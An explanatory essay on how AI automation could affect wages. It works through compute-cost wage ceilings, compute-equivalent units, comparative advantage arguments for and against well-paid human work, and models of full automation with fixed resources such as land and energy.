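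Like robots, online lessons can get around the limit by turning some classroom teaching from a physical task into an intelligence task. Kording and Marinescu find that when intelligence can more easily replace physical work, output grows more but wages fall more steeply in the late stages of automation.

The rise in wages since the 18th century depended on people always being needed for some work that machines could not do, or could not do as cheaply. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because machines did not yet do most of the work there. Autor asks whether anyone would miss the workers if they all stayed at home. As long as production needs workers for some tasks, their marginal product can grow as fast as output, but this no longer holds once machines can do everything.

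Economic growth may not show in advance whether machines will eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which they do and capital ends up with all the income, and another in which 3% of tasks always need people and labour ends up with all the income. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in the two simulations is indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

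## What sets the wage for work that software can also do?

Zhu thinks wages for work that AI agents can do need not fall to zero, even though copying an agent costs almost nothing, because every copy has to run on chips. Chips need factories, electricity and land, so their number is limited and their owners charge rent for them. Zhu therefore treats an agent as a way of turning compute (the processing capacity AI runs on) into office work. The price of compute determines what the agent costs, and so the most a person can earn for the same work.

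### The compute-cost ceiling

Suppose that λ units of AI work replace one hour of human work, that each unit takes k hours on a chip, and that a chip rents for r dollars an hour. An employer can then replace an hour of human work for

λ × k × r

dollars. If the wage is higher than λkr, an employer who wants to keep costs down gives all of the work to software. If it is lower, people do all of it. Employers use both only when the two cost the same. So anyone who still does this work earns at most λkr.

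In the market with 100 workers and demand of L = 200 − 4w, the wage was $25. Suppose software can now do the same work equally well for $16 an hour. At that price employers want 136 workers' worth of work, so all 100 people keep their jobs at $16 and software does the rest. If 20 of them then retire, employers rent more software and the wage stays at $16. Without software, employers would have bid the wage up to $30. This is why Zhu says the market for compute sets the price, not the labour market. It also means dividends or benefits that let some people stop working would no longer raise the pay of those who remain.

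If software costs $3 an hour and nobody will work for less than $12, software does all the work. A low ceiling on wages may therefore lead to lost jobs more than to low pay.

The ceiling applies to individual tasks, not whole occupations. In Zhu's comparison, software can do about 80% of a junior paralegal's work and about 30% of a senior litigation associate's. Zhu expects the paralegal's pay to fall and says the associate's may rise. But the ceiling alone does not imply either change. A law firm can use software for contract review and have its paralegals spend all their time deciding which contracts need a lawyer's attention. Their pay then depends on how many people can make those decisions, much as it did for Autor and Thompson's clerks.

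If Zhu is right, a tax on compute would raise the wage ceiling, and cheaper electricity for data centres would lower it. Breaking up a monopoly in AI chips would make AI cheaper, but it would also lower the pay of people who compete with AI.

### How high is the ceiling?

Zhu illustrates the ceiling with prices from 2024 and 2025, when the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rented for about $2 to $5 an hour. With λ = 1, k = 1 and r = $2, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Zhu also considers a small model that needs a twentieth as much compute (k = 0.05), which might be enough for sorting or summarising documents.

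Rents in late 2026 were higher than $2. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November but does not name the index it used. The rent also depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table gives the ceiling in dollars per hour of human work, with Zhu's original rent of $2 for comparison.

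| | Small model, r = $2 | Small model, r = $2.95 | Large model, r = $2 | Large model, r = $2.95 | Large model, r = $3.53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0.5 (AI more productive) | $0.05 | $0.07 | $1.00 | $1.48 | $1.77 |
| λ = 1 (equally productive) | $0.10 | $0.15 | $2.00 | $2.95 | $3.53 |
| λ = 2 (people more productive) | $0.20 | $0.30 | $4.00 | $5.90 | $7.06 |

Even $7.06 is only about a sixth of the average American reservation wage of $41 an hour.

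The rent is the only part of this calculation that comes from a market. Zhu assumes that k, the H100 time needed to do an hour of a senior professional's work, is between half an hour and two hours, and uses one hour. Zhu also assumes the values of λ. Zhu cites studies in which AI tools saved workers 14 to 40% of their time, but these measured how much AI helps a person, not how much AI it takes to replace one.

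The ceiling would not matter if k were large enough. With λ = 1 and a rent of $2.95, the ceiling reaches $41 when an hour of human work takes about 14 hours on an H100. Zhu's conclusion that the ceiling is low would therefore hold if the true k were five times as high, but not if it were twenty times as high.

Most employers pay a company to run the model rather than renting chips themselves, and they care about the cost of a correctly completed task. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt at something that takes a person half an hour. The ceiling on the person's wage would seem to be $2 an hour. But if a fifth of the attempts fail, and a colleague spends $3 worth of time checking each attempt, a correct result costs ($1 + $3) / 0.8 = $5, and the ceiling is $10 an hour. The cost of attempts has been falling quickly, but the cost of checking falls only if agents need less of it.

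*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI providers charge for, plunged. Phillips attributes the plunge to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If tokens are cheaper because models need less compute, then k has fallen and the ceiling is permanently lower. If providers are selling at a loss, the ceiling could rise again when the price war ends.

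Other evidence suggests that efficiency explains much of the fall in cost. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. This implies that the same AI output became almost 90% cheaper each year. At that rate, a ceiling of $2.95 would fall to about 34 cents in a year. Zhu notes that the ceiling approaches zero if k keeps falling at a steady rate and rents stay the same, unless hardware becomes a bottleneck or models stop improving.

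Rents may change, though. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100's rent falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Contract prices, however, rose from $1.45–$2.00 in December 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Widespread automation would itself push rents up. With k = 1, replacing 100 million people working 40 hours a week would take about 24 million H100s running day and night, and employers competing for those chips would raise the ceiling.

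### When AI is an imperfect substitute

The ceiling is strict only if AI and people are perfect substitutes, so that one replaces the other at a fixed rate however much of each employers use. If people catch errors that software misses, or some clients want to talk to a person, employers will pay more than λkr for at least a few human hours. Zhu's formula for this case amounts to

W = kr × (α/β) × (L_A / L_H)^(1/σ)

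where L_A and L_H are the amounts of AI and human work, σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, and α/β is the weight of human work relative to AI work. Suppose the weights are equal, a unit of AI work costs $2, and employers use 100 units of it for every hour of human work. The wage is $20 if σ is 2 and about $3.17 if σ is 10, and it approaches $2 as σ increases further.

Suppose the cost of AI work then falls to $1 a unit, with σ = 2. If employers still use 100 units for each human hour, the wage halves to $10. If they use 400 units, the wage stays at $20, and above 400 it rises. Zhu concludes that cheaper AI lowers wages, but only by holding constant the number of human hours and the total demand for cognitive work. In the earlier example with desk work and hands-on work, employers could sell everything they produced, and cheap software raised the wage even with an elasticity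 of 2.

Yango gets a similar result in a model of a whole economy, where better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds a threshold well above standard estimates. But the studies Yango cites concern industrial robots and earlier automation, and an agent that can do a complete task may replace people much more easily. Zhu and Yango could both be right, because software may replace people almost perfectly in contract review while increasing demand for other work.

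### When compute can do everything

Other kinds of work help only until machines can do them too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to wages if compute can eventually do every kind of work. In the model, each task has a compute requirement α, the amount of compute needed to do as much of the task as a person would. Technical progress lowers every α to a final value above zero. For physical work, Restrepo treats compute as a bundle that includes energy. For therapy and similar work, α may be very high, but Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. Total compute, Q, is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

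A bottleneck task is one that must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or customer support, and without the price of that work rising indefinitely.

In the long run, people cannot be the only ones who do a bottleneck task. The number of people is limited, so output of the task would stay at the same level while growing compute expanded everything else. An hour of work on the task would become more valuable until it was worth more than the compute needed to replicate it, and employers would switch to compute. Restrepo argues that comparative advantage need not lead people and machines to each specialise, because machines are like a very large country trading with a small one, and in that case the large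 country produces both goods.

We can see what this does to wages in the earlier economy, where 100 workers do desk work (D) and hands-on work (H) to produce D × H / (D + H) units of output worth $100 each. Both tasks are bottlenecks. Suppose a unit of desk work takes 1 unit of compute and a unit of hands-on work takes 4.

With compute alone, the cheapest way to make one unit of output is to combine 3 units of desk work with 1.5 units of hands-on work, which takes 3 + 6 = 9 units of compute. Someone who does an hour of hands-on work saves 4 units of compute, which employers can use for something else. The 100 workers are therefore worth 400 units of compute, and once there is enough compute for machines to do some of both tasks, output is

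Y = (Q + 400) / 9

People and compute used to make each other more productive, but now their contributions just add up. Restrepo calls the 4 units the worker's compute-equivalent units (CEU), the compute needed to replicate the most demanding task the worker can do. People specialise in that task because it saves the most compute, whereas an hour of desk work would save only 1 unit.

If every task is a bottleneck, Restrepo's general formula is

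Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × n(s))

where A is the output from one more unit of compute, n(s) is the number of people with skill s, and the sum covers all skills. The wage for skill s is A × CEU(s). In the example, A is 1/9, so the wage is 4/9 of a unit of output, or $44. This is also Zhu's ceiling, since a unit of compute rents for $11.11 and replacing a worker takes 4 of them.

| Units of compute | Value of output per hour | Rent for a unit of compute | Wage | Labour share |
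| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $2,500 | – | $25 | 100% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $25 | $25 | 50% |
| 200 | $6,667 | $11 | $44 | 67% |
| 1,000 | $15,556 | $11 | $44 | 29% |
| 10,000 | $115,556 | $11 | $44 | 4% |

By the time there are 100 units of compute, everyone has moved to hands-on work. The wage then rises until there are 200 units, when using machines for hands-on work also becomes worthwhile, and stays constant after that. It stays positive because an hour of work still saves 4 units of compute that someone would have to pay for. It stops rising with output because more compute no longer makes workers more productive. Total wages remain at $4,444 while output grows without limit, so the labour share tends to zero.

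The labour share could take a long time to fall that far. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers together perform about 10^21 and might eventually reach 10^54. If replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain performs, replacing all 8 billion people would take roughly 10^26 to 10^28 operations a second, far more than today's computers can perform. Computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would take another 30 to 40 years to reach that level. It could happen much sooner if machines need less compute than brains to do the same job.

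Zhu's ceiling falls towards zero as AI becomes more efficient, but Restrepo's wage does not, because only Zhu holds other prices constant. If both tasks in the example needed half as much compute, a worker would save half as much compute, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would buy the same amount of goods. Workers lose when machines improve at their task faster than at others. If only hands-on work needed less compute, falling from 4 units to 1, the wage would drop from $44 to $25.

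Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research, which makes both compute and workers more productive. The formula then implies that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output. The size of the gap depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β equals 2 and compute grows by 10% a year, output grows by 15% a year and the wages of production workers by 5%.

### Why work left to people pays less

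Some supplementary work may never be worth automating. Suppose it would take 10 units of compute, or $111, to replicate an hour of a musician's performance, and audiences will pay $30 for another hour of live music. Nobody will use compute for this, so musicians keep the work, but only because they earn less than the compute would cost. If they earned more than $111 an hour, it would be cheaper to replace them. Restrepo explains that this kind of work stays with people because so many of them already do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

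A job that machines do not do is therefore not necessarily well paid. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may turn out to be supplementary, in which case many people could keep familiar jobs while their pay fell further and further behind output.

### Gradual change or sudden drops

In the table, compute limits automation. People already know how to automate hands-on work, but employers wait until there is enough compute. Restrepo finds that in this case wages change gradually and total wages rise throughout. The wage for a skill can fall for a while as machines take over the easier tasks that require it, but it rises again once workers have moved to the harder ones.

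Wages can drop suddenly if compute is already plentiful and someone finds the missing algorithm. Suppose an economy has 1,000 units of compute and 100 workers, but only the workers can do hands-on work. Desk work is abundant and hands-on work is scarce, so the workers earn $83 an hour. Then someone finds a way to do hands-on work with 4 units of compute. The wage falls to $44, even though output rises from $9,091 to $15,556 an hour.

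With many skills, some workers would earn large premiums until machines learned their tasks, while others would already have lost their premiums. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees a similar pattern in construction, where workers on data centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects. The comparison is loose, because a rush to build data centres would raise builders' pay whatever AI could do.

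Restrepo thinks the actual path could mix the two. In early 2026 compute was so scarce that H100s for rent without a contract sold out, according to SemiAnalysis. But an algorithm that suddenly made a task cheap to automate could still sharply reduce pay for the people who do it.

### What the result depends on

Restrepo assumes competitive markets, but an employer with few rivals could pay people less than the ceiling. A company that controlled most compute could charge more for it, which would raise the ceiling in dollars but also make goods more expensive. In the main model, labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If land or minerals ran short, each new unit of compute would add less to output, and the wage, A × CEU, would fall along with A.

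The outcome also depends on how much compute grows. If it stopped at 150 units in the example, people would go on doing all the hands-on work for $36 an hour, and the labour share would stay at 60%. There must be enough compute for machines to take over every bottleneck, but the amount does not have to be infinite.

The assumption most open to doubt is that every bottleneck task has a finite α. Jones and Tonetti's simulations showed that a few tasks that always need people can reverse the outcome for labour. Restrepo defends the assumption by asking whether anyone would keep a sick child from an AI system with vast amounts of compute because it lacked the human touch. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for a football match or a wedding speech, where people may care who is doing it. If such work also became ever more valuable as people grew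 richer, no amount of compute could replace the people who do it, and their wages could keep rising with output.

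## Does comparative advantage guarantee people a living wage?

In Restrepo's model, people keep earning after machines can do everything, because each hour they work saves compute that someone can use elsewhere. Economists often reach a similar conclusion through comparative advantage, the idea Ricardo used to explain why countries trade. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than others would. Someone who is worse than an AI system at everything still has a comparative advantage in something, unless they are equally far behind at every task. This explains why there could still be work for people, but not whether it would pay enough to live on.

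### One doctor and one AI system

Suppose an AI system with one unit of compute can produce ten engineering designs or two medical consultations in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up five designs for each consultation, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in consultations.

Suppose also that the person and the AI's owner each spend 80% of their income on designs and 20% on consultations. If the AI makes only designs and the person only sees patients, they produce ten designs and one consultation an hour. For the consultation to account for a fifth of all spending, it must cost 2.5 designs, which is the person's hourly wage. That wage buys two designs and a fifth of a consultation. Working alone, the person would have only 0.8 designs and the same fifth of a consultation. The owner also gains,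 getting the same eight designs an hour but 0.8 consultations instead of 0.4.

If the AI now has ten units of compute, the economy is much richer and people want more consultations than one doctor can provide, so the price of a consultation rises. But if a consultation cost more than five designs, the owner would earn more by moving some compute from engineering to medicine, so the wage stops rising at five designs. It reaches that limit with two units of compute and would be the same with a thousand.

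| Units of compute | Who sees patients | Hourly wage | Person's share of total income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The person | 2.5 designs | 20% |
| 10 | The person and the AI | 5 designs | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | The person and the AI | 5 designs | 0.05% |

This is consistent with Ricardo's theory. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods implies only that at least one country specialises. Here the AI is the large country that produces both goods, and its costs fix their relative price. Once the AI does both tasks, the person, as the small country, gets the whole gain from trade, and the AI's owner would be no worse off without them. Any extra cost of dealing with the person therefore comes out of their wage.

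If food and housing cost the equivalent of three designs per hour worked, the wage covers them when there are ten units of compute but not when there is one. If they cost six designs per hour, the wage is too low no matter how much compute there is. The person's comparative advantage is the same in every case.

### The case for well-paid work

The best-known optimistic argument comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

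The scarce resource for AI is compute. In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop would produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, which is $1,000 more. The human doctor should therefore see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise argues that people stay employed because they are limited by time while AI is limited by compute.

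Critics often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will get. Smith replies that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and that people spend the extra wealth, which raises the value of AI's best uses. He adds that human workers could be very well paid. If output reached $10 million per person, the rich would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

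Smith is right that abundance does not remove the need to choose. Whether the owner has ten units of compute or a thousand, an hour of the person's work saves half a unit, which is worth five designs. More compute alone therefore does not make the person's work more valuable. An owner with an income of 10,000 designs an hour could pay 2,000 for a consultation, but has no reason to when compute can provide one for five designs. The wage would rise if patients insisted on a human doctor, or if AI improved at engineering more than at medicine.

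The person's wage would fall if AI improved mainly at medicine. Suppose a unit of compute could provide 20 consultations instead of two, or ten designs as before. Each consultation would then use only as much compute as half a design, so the person's comparative advantage would switch to engineering and the wage would drop from five designs to one. Smith worries about how people would cope with such switches. If AI took over medicine for a decade and people then regained the comparative advantage, medical schools would have declined in the meantime.

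Smith's example also assumes that the human doctor produces $200 of value. If she produced only $2, it would still make sense for her to see the patient, because the AI would still produce more value doing something else.

### What the principle says about pay

Barnett argues that both sides gain from specialising and trading according to comparative advantage, but that this is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough calories to survive. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* (2026) adds that we cannot infer from comparative advantage how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains. Many people in poor countries already work in whatever they are relatively best at and still cannot afford a healthy diet.

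The principle does provide one kind of floor, since nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off than working alone. Restrepo uses this idea to argue that workers as a group cannot lose from AI that does everything. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they did before AI existed. If the economy already makes the best use of everyone, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must have been adding at least that much outside the zone. In a competitive market, their wages equal what they add.

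The comparison is with an economy that has no automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the earlier example with desk work and hands-on work, people earned $25 before there was any software, $83 just before machines learned the hands-on work, and $44 at the end.

The workers in the zone would also need land, energy and materials. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete for these with the rest of the economy. He replies that AI would help expand their supply and that, even if it did not, the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, so people who rent rather than own land could still be worse off.

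### When people and AI need the same resources

Shared resources are the most serious problem for the optimistic argument. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person can make a video and trade it for two hamburgers, which saves the person 10,000 joules and the AI 10.

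But the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one. If energy is for sale, its owner will sell it to the AI's owner, who can pay more. A person who owns the energy can live on the proceeds, but one who has to buy it may be unable to afford any, even though trade would benefit both sides if each kept its own supply.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage did not save horses from slaughter. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes another of Yudkowsky's examples, that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than Native American land.

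Smith accepts the point about horses. Feed became cheaper, but the land for city stables and the time people spent looking after horses became more valuable in other uses. Smith argues that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without limiting them. Compute limits only AI, but energy limits people too. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up its price until people could not afford food. Markets have favoured distant buyers over local needs before. Smith's example is farms that use most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households run short.

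Smith gives two reasons to expect a better outcome. Governments would probably limit AI's use of resources or tax its owners before letting people starve. And energy may not be the limit on compute. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little, so other bottlenecks must be limiting chip production. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but AI that could do everything might also learn to build chip factories cheaply.

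When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that many readers had taken it as a promise of well-paid work for everyone. He stressed that this outcome is possible rather than certain, and supported some legal limit on data centres to leave enough land and energy for people. Given such a limit, he and the pessimists disagree less about economics than about what governments will do.

### Are people like horses?

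The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok earlier argued that comparative advantage explained why less-skilled workers prospered alongside growing numbers of more-skilled ones. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) instead attributes most of their prosperity to better technology and more capital.

He still thinks people will do better than horses did, because AI is not a perfect substitute for them. An AI that replaces ten software engineers would be a perfect substitute only if it could also replace ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even people with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of just under two. Engines, by contrast, were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. And people own the AI, so they can spend their gains on things that other people provide,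 such as healthcare and restaurant meals.

Tabarrok concludes that because AI is an imperfect substitute for people, more of it always lets them produce more, though their pay can still fall if the price of what they produce falls faster than their output rises. In the doctor example, more compute lets the person produce more only up to two units. Beyond that, half a unit of compute always replaces an hour of the person's work, so the AI is a perfect substitute in the economy as a whole, even though it is ten times as good at one task and only twice as good at the other.

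Tabarrok says his argument would fail if robots improved greatly while AI's intelligence stagnated. In that case, fairly expensive robots with human-like minds would replace many workers without making the economy much richer. The argument could also fail if people came to spend most of their income on status goods in virtual worlds, where AI makes everything.

He expects many people to move up to running research labs or companies staffed by AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models this kind of work. A worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine, but someone better at coordinating can earn more than an AI that is far more competent in every field. But in one simulation, with ten productive workers for every good coordinator, the wages of both groups fall as the AI becomes more competent, while the productive workers leave employment and the coordinators move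 to AI teams.

Nor does an employer necessarily give people the tasks they do more cheaply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that the best choice for one step can depend on who does the steps before and after it. Suppose a job has three steps. An AI can do each for $1, but someone has to spend $4 checking its output before a person can use it. A person can do the middle step for $3, less than the $5 it would cost to have the AI do it and someone check it. But if the person does that step and the AI does the other two, the AI's work has to be checked twice, and the job costs $13. If the AI does all three steps and someone checks only the final result, the job costs $7. The employer would leave the person out even if they worked for free, because the other two steps would still cost $10. However, a longer chain of AI steps is more likely to fail, and if it fails often enough,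 hiring the person becomes worthwhile again.

### Could an economy with such low wages exist?

Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, published a response to Barnett, also posted on the discussion site LessWrong. The response accepts that comparative advantage doesn't determine how high wages will be, but doubts that an economy with wages below subsistence could be coherent. If AI did all the work and nobody could earn a living, it is unclear who the customers would be or where companies would get their profits. It also argues that the purpose of technology is to produce what people need, so a model in which the most advanced technology ever leads to mass starvation must be wrong.

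The response also questions why Barnett treats AI as extra labour. Power looms and trains replaced workers too, yet economists count them as capital, and more capital has usually raised wages. The response predicts that people will become managers of AI and eventually something like a board of directors for the whole economy, living on what they own.

But the AI's owners can be the customers, as the owners of earlier machines could. With 1,000 units of compute in the example, the AI's owner receives 99.95% of all income. Such an economy is unfair but coherent. Calling AI capital doesn't settle the matter either, because looms were capital too, and they raised wages while they still needed people to run them. The response is strongest on ownership and welfare, where it largely agrees with Barnett.

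### Byrnes's trilemma

Economists disagree about this partly because two of their usual rules give opposite answers. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), sets out three principles, each with plenty of historical support:

- When the number of workers grows, people find new productive things for them to do, so labour keeps its value.
- When demand for a manufactured product grows, producers expand and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls.
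- The world economy does not keep growing by far more than 100% a year.

AI that could do whatever skilled and ambitious adults do would be both labour and a manufactured product. The first principle implies that the chips, electricity and robots it needs would stay expensive and people would keep some well-paid work, while the second implies that those inputs would become cheap. Byrnes guesses that such AI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. If so, people competing with it could not earn enough to eat.

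Which of these happens depends on whether demand or supply grows faster. Companies profit by building more AI while it is expensive and by finding new uses for it while it is cheap. Byrnes concludes that demand and supply would both grow very fast and the economy would grow explosively, so the third principle is the one that fails. But he deliberately leaves open which would grow faster, so we can't tell from his conclusion what people would earn.

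Even the first principle may not help people. One commenter on Byrnes's essay imagines an economy with 100 AI workers for every person. Unemployment could then be only 1% even if no human had a job.

Another commenter objects that "high" and "low" mean nothing without a unit. A chip can be expensive compared with what someone could earn by using it but cheap compared with the whole economy, so the first two principles need not conflict. Likewise, as compute grows from one unit to a thousand, the doctor's wage doubles when measured in designs but falls from 20% to 0.05% of total income.

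A third commenter thinks wages could plummet while the prices of manufactured goods fall even faster. People would then live in luxury by today's standards, except for things like housing. But a living wage has to cover housing and food, and both need land and energy that data centres can also use.

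## Would wages across the economy fall if machines could do everything?

Full automation means that machines can do every kind of work without people, at less than today's labour cost. Almost any economic model implies that it would greatly increase output and greatly reduce the labour share. The average wage depends on both, so it could rise or fall. If output per worker grew a hundredfold while the labour share fell from 65% to 1%, the average wage would rise by about half. If output per worker grew only tenfold, with the same fall in the labour share, the average wage would fall by 85%.

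The economist Philip Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that we cannot predict from theory alone whether wages would rise or fall. In his experience, people with strong opinions either way often rely on an assumption they have not noticed.

### Three automated economies

Trammell writes output, Y, as a function of capital, K (equipment, including computers and robots), and labour, L. A measures how productive capital is, and B measures how productive labour is. AK is therefore the effective amount of capital, and doubling B has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers. In the table, B and L both equal 1 while AK grows, and the wage equals the marginal product of labour.

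| Output | AK | Y | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y = AK + BL | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| | 100 | 101 | 1 | 1% |
| Y = (√AK + √BL)² | 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| | 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| Y = √(AK + BL) | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| | 99 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

If output is Y = AK + BL, with B = 1, machines and people are perfect substitutes. A worker adds one unit of output however many machines there are, so the wage stays at 1 while the economy grows.

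With Y = (√AK + √BL)², where the elasticity of substitution is 2, machines can still produce everything by themselves, but machines and people make each other slightly more productive. When AK is 100, machines alone would produce 100 units and people alone would produce 1, but together they produce 121. As AK rises from 1 to 100, the wage rises from 2 to 11, even though the labour share falls from 50% to 9%.

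With Y = √(AK + BL), machines and people are again perfect substitutes, but something else, such as land, is in fixed supply. Quadrupling both machines and workers only doubles output, so returns to scale are decreasing. Each new robot leaves less land for every other robot and worker, and the wage falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

Robots that enter a single occupation push down the price of what it produces. Workers in that occupation therefore have reason to worry that no one will pay them well if a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The worry applies to the whole economy only if returns to scale are decreasing there as well. If they are constant, Trammell argues, the kilowatt-hour becomes valuable too, because it can produce so much.

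### Returns to scale and substitutability

Trammell summarises in a table how full automation affects wages, assuming that machines become very plentiful or productive and that B stays the same.

| Returns to scale | Gross but not perfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decreasing | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Rise | Rise |

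Returns could be increasing if a larger economy allowed more specialisation. Trammell doubts this effect is strong, because opening borders between similar countries does not raise their output much. He also thinks natural resources account for too small a share of income to make returns decrease much. He therefore considers constant returns a reasonable approximation as long as the economy does not become too different from today's.

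If returns are decreasing and machines are imperfect substitutes for people, the effect on wages depends on how important the fixed resource, such as land, is. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) derives a condition for the case in which the resource always receives the same share of income and only machines improve. Wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is less than one divided by that share. If land receives half of all income, the limit is 2, and at exactly 2 the wage stays the same however many machines there are. If land receives 5%, the limit is 20, so machines would have to be very close substitutes for people before scarce land lowered wages.

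If returns to scale are constant and machines are perfect substitutes for workers, adding machines does not change the wage, but the wage does depend on how much equipment it takes to make a robot. Suppose output is √(E × N), where E is the amount of equipment and N is the number of workers, human or robotic. Owners can turn c units of equipment into one robot, and they do so until there are c units of equipment for each worker. The wage is then ½√c. If a robot takes 16 units of equipment to make, the wage is 2, and if it takes 100, the wage is 5. If engineers reduce the equipment needed from 16 units to 4, the wage falls from 2 to 1.

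In this economy, robots are like immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. They do not permanently lower wages as long as owners accumulate enough equipment for both people and robots. But owners have less reason to provide that equipment when robots are cheap.

Trammell and Korinek point out that high wages can bring about full automation. If a robot costs 16 units of equipment, nobody builds one until each worker has more than 16 units to work with. As equipment accumulates and wages rise, even an expensive robot eventually becomes worth building.

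### When capital leaves the workers

Trammell argues that better machines need not raise wages, even if returns are constant and machines are not perfect substitutes for workers, because owners can move capital from uses that help workers to uses that do not need them. Economists often assume that wages must rise under these conditions.

Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital and one unit of labour. Each unit of capital can produce A units of output without people. People can also use capital as equipment, and E units of equipment then yield √E units of output. Owners divide their capital so that the last unit earns the same in both uses.

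| Output per unit of capital without people (A) | Capital that people use | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.01% |

At the start, capital is equally productive with or without workers, and workers use all of it. When robots become twice as productive, owners move three-quarters of the capital into robots, and the wage halves. The wage keeps falling towards zero as robots improve, even though total output grows rapidly. This happens without land or any other fixed resource. Adding capital of the same quality would leave the wage unchanged, so the fall comes from the improvement in robots.

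Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress "labor-depleting". Wages can still rise if the technology that people use improves quickly enough. If equipment receives a third of the income in the part of the economy where people work, people's productivity has to grow more than half as fast as the robots'. If equipment receives half, as in the table, people's productivity has to grow faster than the robots'.

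### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

Barnett bases his case for falling wages on decreasing returns. If someone could copy the whole Earth, with every worker, tool and piece of land, output would double. But investors can build more machines and more AI, and they can't build more land. Barnett therefore uses the formula

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c

where M is land, A is now the general level of technology, and the exponents a, b and c add up to one. AI that can do any job counts as additional labour.

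Suppose a is 0.65, b is 0.30 and c is 0.05. If AI doubles the effective workforce while other capital stays the same, the wage falls by about 22%. If other capital doubles too, the wage falls by only 3.4%, because land is then the only input that hasn't doubled.

Barnett thinks the larger fall is a real possibility in the near future. The world's stock of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge project requiring years of planning and permits. AI workers could therefore multiply much faster than the factories, roads and other equipment they need. But AI workers could also help build that equipment and speed up research, which would raise A. Barnett expects innovation to keep wages from falling for many years, perhaps even after AI is widely used.

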